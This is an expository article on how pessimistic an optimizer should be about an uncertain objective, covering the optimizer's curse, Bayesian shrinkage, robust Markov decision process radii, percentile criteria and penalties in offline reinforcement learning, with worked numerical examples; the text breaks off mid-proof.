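# How pessimistic an optimizer should be about its own objective

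## Optimizing an uncertain objective, and what pessimism means

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of options and returns the one with the highest score. In most practical uses, it has no direct access to what its designers want maximized, the *true objective*, so they give it an estimate to maximize instead, the *proxy objective*. For example, a drug company chooses among compounds using trial data, and a laboratory trains a language model against a learned score for good answers. Pessimism, in its technical sense, means lowering the scores of options whose value is uncertain before choosing among them. A single adjustable number, the *pessimism level*, usually sets how much the scores are lowered.

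### The optimizer's curse

The case for marking down estimates starts from a statistical effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of 0. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, even though the option's true value is 0. The average gap is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

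The proof takes one line. Write $V_i$ for the estimate of option $i$, $\mu_i$ for its true value, $i^*$ for the option with the highest estimate and $b$ for the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*}-\mu_b \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_b$, and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds $V_{i^*}$. If the estimates are unbiased, $V_b-\mu_b$ averages zero, so the disappointment $V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}$ averages zero or more.

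The gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values is largest when all the options have equal true values. As the true values spread out, the best option is chosen more often and the gap shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) corrects the gap for true values of −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The gap also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If one wrong assumption inflates every estimate equally, picking the highest adds no further optimism.

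The analyst may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the problem to the naive forecast of value, which is too high because the selection favors options that look good. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the forecast error from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and only the forecast needs correcting.

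When some options are estimated with more error than others, an optimizer can end up choosing a worse option. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing thirty programs whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for fifteen of the programs and 200 for the other fifteen, the speculative ones. The speculative programs were no better on average, yet one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and ignoring the whole group saved nearly twice as many lives. Including them raised the winner's estimated value but lowered its true value. This is a small instance of *overoptimization*, optimizing a proxy objective so far that the true objective falls.

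### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has seen the estimates. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of the raw estimate and the prior mean $m$:

$$\hat v_i = k_i V_i + (1-k_i)\,m, \qquad k_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var(true)}}{\mathrm{Var(true)}+\mathrm{Var(noise)}} .$$

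In titotal's simulation, $k$ is 0.8 for the well-studied programs and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With $m=0$, a speculative program therefore needs four times the raw estimate of a well-studied one to rank equal. After the correction, the evaluator picked a well-studied program 90% of the time. It chose correctly between the two groups 75% of the time, whereas the raw ranking had been wrong about 70% of the time. In the example with three worthless options, the true values don't vary, so $k=0$ and every estimate shrinks to the correct value, 0.

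The factor can shrink estimates heavily in practice. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for better prompts, and it corrects the measured gains of the winning prompts. The true gains had an estimated mean of 1.02 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1.88, against an average noise of 3.05. That gives $k\approx 0.28$, so a measured gain of 5 points with average noise would be corrected to about 2.1 points.

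This is enough, even though the formula has no term for selection or the number of options. Given all the estimates, $\hat v_i$ is the average true value of option $i$. The choice depends only on those estimates, so learning that option $i$ won adds no information. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for online experiments. It also confirms the result in 10,000 simulated experiments, where the shrunken estimates of the winners showed no bias at any threshold for winning when the prior was correct. The result requires each true effect to be a fresh draw from the prior, so it fails if someone tests one product change many times and keeps only the successes.

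So a designer with the right prior and noise model doesn't need further pessimism, at least if average value is what matters. But these are hard to get, and Ben-Haim asks, "Where do you get these pdf's?" (probability densities). As titotal points out, nobody observes the spread of true values directly, only a mixture of true differences and errors.

Shrinkage can therefore be too weak or too strong. If errors have heavier tails than the model assumes, so that huge errors are more common than a normal curve implies, shrinkage is too weak for the extreme estimates, which are where the winner comes from. If the true values have the heavier tails, shrinkage is too strong, and in the most extreme of Mudd and colleagues' simulations it did worse than no correction. They also compared the methods on 167 Meta experiments that the company had later repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage cut the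 average error by 12% relative to the raw estimates, and a variant that shrinks extreme results less cut it by 21%. Extra pessimism about the winners would have made those forecasts worse.

### What pessimism adds

Errors in the prior do more harm when the optimizer is strong. *AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up by an AI safety research team, observes that optimal actions usually lie outside the region where the designers have data about true value. Estimates of value there depend mostly on the prior, which is the part the designers are least able to check.

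In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) considers designers who have several candidate objectives and maximize a weighted average of them. He grants that nothing beats this if the true objective really is drawn from their distribution. Otherwise the average is another imperfect proxy, and a powerful optimizer may find an option that scores well on most candidates and terribly on the true objective. In his rough worst-case analysis, the true objective must have more than half the total weight to guarantee that the optimizer takes it into account at all. A commenter replies that the losses stay limited if the designers know that value drops steeply when some key feature is missing, and build that in. Demski agrees that some further assumption is necessary but doubts that this is the right one.

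Suppose ten candidate objectives have equal weight. Option A scores 10 on nine of them and −50 on the tenth, and option B scores 3 on all ten. The averages are 4 and 3, so averaging selects A. A rule that ranks options by their worst score selects B. This rule protects against low scores on every listed objective, however small its weight, but here it gives up 7 points on nine of the ten. It also doesn't protect against low scores on objectives missing from the list.

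An optimizer can use any degree of pessimism between taking the average and assuming the worst conceivable case. Ben-Haim describes a set of possible true values in which each may differ from its estimate $V_i$ by up to $\psi$ times its error scale $s_i$. The worst value of option $i$ in that set is $V_i-\psi s_i$. An estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty is a *lower confidence bound*, so in this simple setting taking the worst case over a set is equivalent to subtracting a penalty. Suppose a speculative program has an estimate of 250 and an error scale of 200, while a well-studied one has an estimate of 150 and an error scale of 50. At $\psi=0.5$ the bounds are 150 and 125, so the speculative program ranks first. At $\psi=1$ they are 50 and 100, so the well-studied program does. The ranking switches at $\psi=2/3$. The formula contains no prior, but someone still has to choose $\psi$,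 and that choice determines which program ranks first.

### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning extends the problem from single choices to sequences of choices. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a *state* $s$, such as a patient's condition. The decision-maker takes an *action* $a$, such as prescribing a drug, and receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$. The next state then follows the transition probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. For a language model, the state can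 be a prompt and the action a whole answer, so the policy gives the probability of each answer to each prompt.

*KL divergence* measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probability 0.5 each before training, and 0.9 and 0.1 after. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$ nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. If training instead makes a model always give an answer it originally gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats.

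### Three adjustable numbers

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designers define an *uncertainty set* of all transition models $P$ within a *radius* $\psi$ of their best estimate $\hat P$, and look for the policy with the highest value under the worst model in the set. In *offline reinforcement learning*, they have a fixed dataset and no new interaction. They penalize an action's estimated long-run value $\hat Q(s,a)$ more heavily if the action is rare in the data, and the *conservatism coefficient* $\alpha$ is the weight of that penalty. In language-model training, the score $\hat r$ often comes from a *reward model*, which is trained on preference judgements to score answers. The designers subtract a penalty for divergence from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which training started, and the *KL coefficient* $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of divergence.

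| Setting | What the optimizer maximizes | Level at zero | Level at infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Markov decision process | $\min_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\psi} V^\pi_P$ | The estimated model counts as exact | Any transition is possible, so the estimate is irrelevant |
| Offline reinforcement learning | $\hat Q(s,a)-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{penalty}(s,a)$ | Estimated values count in full, even for actions absent from the data | Only the penalty counts, so the policy keeps to well-covered actions |
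| Language-model training | $\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | The score is the only guide | The policy never leaves the reference policy |

With an infinite radius, every action might lead to the worst state, so the future is equally bad whatever the policy does. The best plan is then to take the largest immediate reward, which isn't caution in the everyday sense. An infinite $\beta$ makes training pointless because the policy can't move away from the reference policy. Finite values of $\beta$ have a gradual effect. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one scores 1 point higher, the best policy gives that answer 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.1$. Some designers train several reward models and subtract $\lambda$ times their disagreement, which has the same form as the penalty with $\alpha$.

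### Doubt about the world and doubt about the reward

These numbers guard against different kinds of uncertainty. In a robust Markov decision process, the designers usually know what they want but not how the world will respond. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function, though they note that the assumption is inessential. Offline reinforcement learning is mostly similar, since the dataset records the rewards and the uncertainty concerns actions that the data barely cover. Language-model training is nearly the reverse, and it is the only one of the three settings where the uncertainty is about the objective itself. The designers know how each word extends a text but not whether the score reflects what people want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization", where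 regularization means a restraint such as the KL penalty.

The optimizer's curse applies whether designers are uncertain about the world or about the reward, since it requires only picking the highest of several noisy estimates. Designers who are uncertain about the world can test a policy by running it and adding up the rewards. This doesn't help if they doubt the reward itself, because running the policy only produces more of the score in question. They need some outside judgement of what the score was supposed to measure.

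Anyone who uses $\psi$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$ therefore faces three questions. The first is whether to set the level from a theorem, from data, or by trying values until the results look good. The second is how to find out if the level was wrong. Meta could repeat 167 experiments, but a hospital can't treat the same patients again under another policy. The third is how much usefulness they lose in exchange for the protection. Berman and colleagues warn that overly conservative confidence intervals may lead managers to reject a change that would have helped. That loss is easy to miss because nobody sees how a rejected option would have performed.

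## Sizing the uncertainty set of a robust Markov decision process

One statistical method for choosing the radius $\psi$ of a robust Markov decision process is to make the uncertainty set just large enough that it almost certainly contains the true transition probabilities. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate and calculate the radius from the data. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, tested this method and an alternative on simulated problems where they knew the right answer. The method's lower bounds never failed, although the tests allowed a 5% failure rate, so the sets were larger than necessary.

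### The robust Bellman update

Designers who know the transition probabilities can solve a Markov decision process by repetition. They start with a guess $v(s)$ at the value of each state. They replace it with the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and repeat until the numbers settle. The replacement step is the Bellman update. The robust version adds a minimum:

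$$(\hat T v)(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P_{s,a}}\bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p^{\top}v$ is the average value of the next state under the probabilities $p$. Each action is scored under the least favorable probabilities in its set, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. If every set contains the true probabilities, the converged values are a lower bound on the policy's true performance.

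Petrik and Russell use sets of the form

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ \lVert p-\hat p_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}\,\},$$

where $\hat p_{s,a}$ is the estimate and the L1 distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. Moving 0.1 of probability from one next state to another changes two entries by 0.1 each, which uses up 0.2 of distance. The largest possible distance is 2. To find the worst member of the set, one takes $\psi/2$ of probability away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable one. The loss is at most $\psi/2$ times the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values, as Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, show.

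### The Hoeffding radius

The most common radius makes no assumption about what the true probabilities look like. Suppose the data record action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times. The L1 distance between the true and estimated probabilities is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, limits the chance that one particular group's error exceeds $\psi/2$ to $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S$ groups, and with $A$ actions there are $SA$ state-action pairs. Adding up all these chances and keeping the total below $\delta$ gives

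$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} .$$

In an example with three states, one action and $\delta=0.1$, the estimated probabilities are $(0.3,0.2,0.5)$ and the next-state values are $(0,0,1)$. The plain estimate of the next value is therefore 0.5.

| Recorded transitions $n$ | Radius $\psi$ | Worst-case next value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
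| 27,400 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Ten observations, five of which led to the valuable state, are too few to guarantee any value. Halving the radius of the uncertainty set takes four times as much data.

The accepted failure rate $\delta$ has little effect on the radius. At $n=100$, cutting $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the radius only from 0.33 to 0.45, and even $\delta=1$, which permits failure every time, gives 0.25. Most of the radius comes from adding up the chances of failure over all groups of states, and this sum grows quickly with the number of states $S$. To hold $\psi$ steady as $S$ grows, designers need the number of samples per state-action pair to grow roughly in proportion to $S$, so the whole dataset must grow as about $S^2$.

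Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller radius for problems where the designers know the order of the states from best to worst. Only groups of the form "the $k$ best states" then matter, so $S$ replaces $2^S$ in the formula. For 20 states, 2 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=100$, this cuts the radius from 0.64 to 0.44. They use the smaller radius in their tests even where the order is unknown, to see how much a better inequality of this kind could help.

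### Credible sets

With a Bayesian approach, designers can measure the uncertainty directly. They choose a prior over the transition probabilities, update it on the data, and draw many samples from the posterior. They then take the smallest ball around the posterior mean that leaves out at most a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples. The radius of this *credible set* has no closed form, but they can find it just by sorting the samples by their distance from the mean.

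In the example with ten observations, a prior that treats all probability vectors as equally likely in effect adds one imaginary observation of each next state. The posterior mean of the third probability is then 6/13, or 0.46. The credible radius is about 0.62 instead of 1.05, and the worst-case value is 0.15 instead of 0. An informative prior would shrink the radius further. As with any Bayesian correction, the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

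### Why a set need not contain the true model

Both methods look for a set that contains the true probabilities. That is sufficient for a valid lower bound, but it isn't necessary. The bound needs only

$$\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^{\top}\hat v\;\le\;(p^{*}_{s,a})^{\top}\hat v ,$$

where $p^*$ is the truth and $\hat v$ the value function that the robust calculation ends up with. So the set has to contain one model that is at least as bad as the truth, as measured by $\hat v$.

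In the example, only the third next state has value, so only its probability matters. Under the posterior, that probability has about a 3.3% chance, or $\delta/(SA)$, of being below 0.22. A set containing a single distribution, which gives the third state a probability of 0.22, therefore yields a valid bound of 0.22. This set has a radius of zero and almost certainly doesn't contain the true distribution, but its bound is better than the credible set's 0.15 at the same accepted risk.

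The credible set is looser because its bound holds, with probability $1-\delta$, for every value function and every policy at the same time. The designers only need it to hold for the one policy they will deploy and its value function, both of which they can compute from the data without knowing $p^*$.

Because $\hat v$ depends on the sets and the best sets depend on $\hat v$, Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), builds the sets iteratively. It starts with one candidate value function and builds, for each state and action, the smallest ball that contains a sufficiently bad model for that candidate. It then solves the robust problem with these balls. If the bound is valid for the resulting value function, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds that function to its list of candidates and repeats the process with balls that contain a sufficiently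 bad model for each candidate.

The balls grow when the candidates disagree. For a second candidate with values $(2,1,0)$, a bad model gives the third state a high probability, while for the first candidate a bad model gives it a low probability, so a single ball must reach both. The loop may not end, and the suggested fallback is to use credible sets for any pairs still unsettled after a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee covers only the policy that RSVF returns, not other policies assessed with the same sets.

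### Violation rates as a test of calibration

Petrik and Russell generated their data from known models, so they could measure the *safety violation rate*, which is how often a claimed lower bound exceeded the policy's true performance. The text gives the accepted rate as 5% throughout, though a figure caption for the last problem implies 10%.

The smallest test was a single Bellman update with five next states, with values from 1 to 5, run across 200 simulated datasets of each size. The violation rate was 0% for the Hoeffding and credible sets and 5% for RSVF. The plain estimate came closest to the true value on average, but when treated as a bound it was violated too often to offer meaningful safety. Violation rates were nearly the same in an inventory problem with a more informative prior.

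The next experiments used two full decision problems. RiverSwim is a standard benchmark in which a swimmer must swim upstream to reach the large reward. The other problem was a population model with 20 levels, where a manager decides at each step whether to apply a costly treatment that slows growth. Every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0% on both problems. RSVF still gave the tightest bounds of the robust methods, and the credible sets beat the Hoeffding sets by a wide margin only where the prior was informative.

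A violation rate of 0% is consistent with the guarantee, which only sets an upper limit on violations, but it shows that the sets are too large for the stated risk. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a method with a true violation rate of 5% would produce no violations in 100 datasets only about 0.6% of the time. The oversized sets give a designer who asked for 95% confidence something close to certainty, but they lower the guaranteed value.

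*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) describes the same gap in single-step problems. The researchers sized the sets by conformal calibration, choosing the radius from prediction errors on held-out data. Even where the sets covered the uncertain parameters about as often as intended, the bounds on regret held 99.2% to 100% of the time. Better calibration of the set therefore doesn't fix the problem, because it doesn't calibrate the decision.

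The violation rate is a good test of $\psi$ because it can show too much pessimism as well as too little. But computing it requires the true model, so with real data the designers can only run the test in a simulation they built from the same data and assumptions.

### Worst cases in every state at once

RSVF hit its target exactly on a single update but missed it on whole problems, which suggests that the excess pessimism comes from combining the states. Part of it comes from dividing the allowed risk among the sets. With 20 states and 2 actions, keeping the total risk at 5% means that each of the 40 sets may fail only 0.125% of the time, even though most of those failures would do no harm.

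The larger part comes from *rectangularity*, the assumption that each state-action pair has its own set and that the worst case can occur in all of them together. If ten states have independent estimation errors, the chance that all ten fall in their worst 5% is about one in ten trillion. A rectangular worst case assumes something like this at every step, so small losses add up. If the worst case lowers the value of every state by 0.05 at each step, the total shortfall is 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 5 at a discount factor of 0.99.

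*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes, illustrates the rectangularity assumption with an example. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$, and the other leads there with probability $1-p$. Suppose the data place $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. A policy that picks between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. A rectangular set gives each action its own worst case, 0.3, so the policy's guaranteed probability of reaching the good state falls to 0.3, even though no value of $p$ gives both actions a probability that low.

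Designers accept this because rectangular sets let them apply the robust Bellman update one state at a time. Without some structure of this kind, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Some compromises limit how many states can have transition probabilities that deviate from their estimates at once, and others make the probabilities in all states depend on a few common factors.

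Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) applied the common-factor approach to hospital records in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*. They studied when to move a patient from the general ward to intensive care before an emergency forces the move. They began with 296,381 hospitalizations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California and kept 174,632 after exclusions. The state is one of ten severity scores, which the hospitals update every six hours. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow because there is so much data, with margins between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

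From these intervals the researchers built three uncertainty sets. One was rectangular, and the other two tied the severity levels together through eight shared factors, which stand for influences such as genetics or demographics. The policy that took the estimates at face value transferred patients from severity 6 upward, while the robust policy started at 5 under all three sets. In this model pessimism means intervening earlier, because the main danger is deterioration on the ward. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the robust threshold is never higher than the ordinary one.

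In a simulation of the whole hospital, the worst case in the narrowest factor set raised mortality by 18% to 23%, and the worst cases in the other two sets raised it by 40% to 50%. When the researchers drew 20 transition matrices at random from within the confidence intervals, mortality differed from the baseline by 3.8% on average and 8.8% at most. They conclude that random checks are too optimistic. The same results could also mean that the worst case requires a combination of errors that hardly ever occurs. The right interpretation depends on whether the errors share a cause, which can't be determined from the confidence intervals.

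The comparison also doesn't show how much the common factors help. The set with the mildest worst case had common factors, but it also applied the smallest margin of any severity level to all of them. The other factor set had worst cases about as severe as the rectangular one. $\psi$ covers only the transition probabilities. The researchers picked the rewards for survival, death and time on the ward by hand, and report that the thresholds depend heavily on those choices.

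### Choosing a risk instead of a radius

Few hospital managers could say what L1 distance they are comfortable with. They might be able to say what chance of disappointment they would accept. The *percentile criterion* asks for the policy with the highest performance level $y$ that the true performance will reach with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{y}\;\bigl\{\,y:\ \Pr\bigl[V^{\pi}_{P}\ge y\bigr]\ge 1-\delta\,\bigr\}.$$

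The probability is over the posterior for the transition model $P$. At $\delta=0$ the criterion is the worst case over everything the posterior allows, and at $\delta=0.5$ it is the median. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) describes 0.05 as a typical choice. The radius is then set to achieve the chosen risk rather than by preference.

Solving the criterion exactly is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it with a rectangular robust problem and bound what the approximation loses. If the sets jointly contain the true model with probability $1-\delta$, the robust guarantee falls short of the best achievable $y$ by at most

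$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s,a}\;\mathrm{span}(s,a).$$

The span is the largest difference in expected value between any two models in the set for that state and action. So the set's width matters only in the direction that affects value.

The example has three outcomes with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their posterior mean probabilities are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05, so the expected reward is 0.19. At $\delta=0.2$ an ordinary L1 ball guarantees −0.06, which makes a good bet look like a loss. A ball of about the same volume, reshaped so that the probability of the bad outcome can vary less and the other two can vary more, guarantees 0.16. The exact answer to this small problem is about 0.15, so the reshaped set loses essentially nothing, and its reported figure is, if anything, slightly high.

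Russel and colleagues measured the effect on RiverSwim with 100 samples for each state and action. The table gives each method's guaranteed returns, which may be well below what the policies would achieve.

| Type of L1 set | Guarantee at 50% accepted risk | Guarantee at 5% accepted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 498 | 490 |
| Hoeffding, reshaped | 1,392 | 655 |
| Credible | 8,198 | 2,278 |
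| Credible, reshaped | 30,015 | 21,591 |

Reshaping the credible set raised the guarantee more than accepting ten times the risk did. The plain Hoeffding guarantee hardly changes with $\delta$. Several other methods in the same experiment also returned exactly 490.18, so this is probably the floor on the return, reached when the sets are too large for the data to matter. A designer who varies $\delta$ and sees no change in the guarantee could mistake this for evidence that the policy is robust.

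### Radii in closed form

Theory has continued to extend the list of cases with a known safe radius. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, covers continuous states and actions, where a random disturbance drives the system and the designers have $N$ independent samples of it. The designers want low costs here, so the robust value is an upper bound on the true cost. For one common distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance, the radius should satisfy

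$$\left(\frac{\ln(2c_1/\delta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/m}\;\le\;\psi\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}.$$

The left side makes the set large enough to contain the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the right side keeps it small enough that the policy's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most $\varepsilon$. The disturbance has $m\ge 3$ dimensions, and $\Delta$ grows with the size of the costs and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the left side is larger than the right, no radius meets both requirements and the designers need more data.

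Halving the left side of the formula takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ also depend on how heavy the tails of the true distribution are, which the designers don't know. They therefore have to judge how heavy the tails are before they can use the formula to choose $\psi$.

Ramani also shows that a radius of zero can't provide the same guarantee. He constructs a small problem in which, for any odd number of samples, the plain estimate is a valid bound on the cost only half the time. More data doesn't remove this form of the optimizer's curse, though the disappointment can still shrink.

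Another of his results bounds the loss when designers deploy a policy under conditions different from those that produced the data. The bound has two parts. The first depends on the radius and can shrink as the sample grows. The second depends on how far the new conditions differ from the old, and more samples do not reduce it. A radius derived from sampling theory does not account for this second part.

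### Choosing the radius by results

The alternative is to try several radii and keep the one whose decisions perform best on held-out data. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that modern machine learning leaves little other option, because a neural network's predictions may usually be accurate, but any provable bound on their error is too loose to give a useful uncertainty set.

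Their experiments use a single-step problem, a version of the knapsack problem. The optimizer buys quantities of 50 items at the lowest total cost, subject to a minimum total weight, and the item costs are uncertain. They ran 25 combinations of problem and dataset, each with 4,000 observed cost vectors for training and 1,000 for testing. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the average cost vector, and with this shape the robust problem reduces to minimizing

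$$\text{average cost}+\psi\times\text{standard deviation of the cost}.$$

Kurtz and van Parys compared radii up to the one whose ellipsoid contains 99% of the training data. With normally distributed costs, ellipsoids with up to about a third of that radius gave the best compromises between average and worst test cost. Above roughly 40% of it, enlarging the ellipsoid raised both costs. The ellipsoids that performed well contained no training or test points. The formal guarantee applies only to cost vectors inside the ellipsoid, so they call the guarantee practically useless.

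The guarantee is empty if it requires the set to contain the cost vector, but the radii are less risky than this suggests. In 50 dimensions a typical cost vector lies about 7 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in 50 directions add up, and the 99% ellipsoid has a radius of about 8.7. Yet the cost of any one purchase plan is a single normally distributed number, which exceeds its average by 8.7 standard deviations less than once in a quadrillion times. At $\psi=3$, near the upper end of the good range, the plan's cost exceeds the bound about 0.1% of the time. A 5% violation rate corresponds to $\psi\approx1.6$, which is also in the good range. So the test results roughly agree with the percentile criterion, while containment requires a much larger radius, as one would expect from Petrik and Russell's argument.

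This calculation relies on the normal distribution. Kurtz and van Parys also tested costs with very heavy tails, where a few observations are enormous. In those tests, the robust plans had nearly the best worst-case costs but much higher average costs, and at the 90th percentile they did worse than a plan with no protection. So whether the radius was right depends on which of these figures the designers care about, and that can't be determined from validation data.

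Kurtz and van Parys propose considering a range of radii instead of choosing one. For every radius in the range, their method compares a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest that any decision could achieve, and keeps the gap under a cap. This gave better compromises than the fixed radii in most of their tests. Designers still have to use judgement to choose how fast the cap may grow with the radius.

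Selecting by results can also reduce coverage unintentionally. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to set a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 American stocks. The radius was meant to cover 90% of forecast errors, but the training also rewarded good investment results and small radii, and actual coverage was 76%. The portfolio returned 26% a year over the 515-day test, against −25% for one that used the same kind of forecasts without any protection. A fixed radius that Guo picked on validation data returned 27%.

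Calibration still mattered. When Guo removed the part of the training that tied the radius to forecast errors, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 11% a year. These results all come from one period of market history, so the ranking of the two robust portfolios means little, though the gap between them and the unprotected portfolio is large.

*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) presents a method that estimates two upper limits for each candidate level of robustness, one on how often the outcome will fall outside the set and one on the regret relative to a decision made with hindsight. Designers see the whole curve before picking a point on it, so they give up any coverage deliberately.

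These methods require the outcomes of decisions that weren't taken. For a portfolio, these are easy to get, since anyone can look up the prices afterwards and compute the return on any other mix of stocks. But hospital records don't show what would have happened if a patient who wasn't transferred had been.

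## How much pessimism theory recommends for a fixed dataset

Hospital records and other fixed datasets usually hold plenty of data on a few options and very little on the rest. Offline reinforcement learning starts from such a dataset, and theorists have studied how strongly to penalize the options with little data. Their theorems help show how the penalty should vary between options, but they help much less with its overall size, and theorists disagree about whether it should be above zero.

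### The lower confidence bound rule

The simplest case is a bandit problem, a single choice among $k$ options with no later states to worry about. The dataset contains $n_i$ observed rewards for option $i$, with average $\hat\mu_i$. The lower confidence bound rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, $c$ is the number of standard errors subtracted. The rule is plain maximization when $c=0$ and optimistic when $c$ is negative. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learners use optimism to explore, because trying an uncertain option produces data about it. Optimism has no such benefit when the dataset is fixed.

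Suppose option A has an average of 0.5 from 1,000 observations and option B has an average of 0.9 from 2. At $c=0.5$ the scores are 0.48 and 0.55, so the rule picks B. At $c=1$ they are 0.47 and 0.19, so it picks A. The choice changes from B to A at $c\approx0.59$. Since $c$ is the only adjustable part of the formula, the person who sets it determines which option the rule picks.

One way to set $c$ is with Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the radius in the previous section. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses $c=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, which makes all $k$ lower bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For two options and $\delta=0.05$, this gives $c=2.72$, so the rule picks A. Even $\delta=1$, which guarantees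 nothing, gives $c=1.18$, so the rule picks A at every confidence level.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general argument for leaning this way. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the proxy objective, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one that maximizes the proxy. Then

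$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\min_x\Bigl(\bigl[f(x^*)-f(x)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)+\max_x\bigl(\hat f(x)-f(x)\bigr).$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy doesn't badly underestimate, but the second is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overestimate any option. Subtracting a penalty increases underestimation and reduces overestimation, which is usually worthwhile.

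In the bandit case the benefit takes one line to prove. Write $b_i=c/\sqrt{n_i}$, suppose every true mean $\mu_i$ is within $b_i$ of its estimate, and let $j$ be the option that the rule picks. For any other option $i$,

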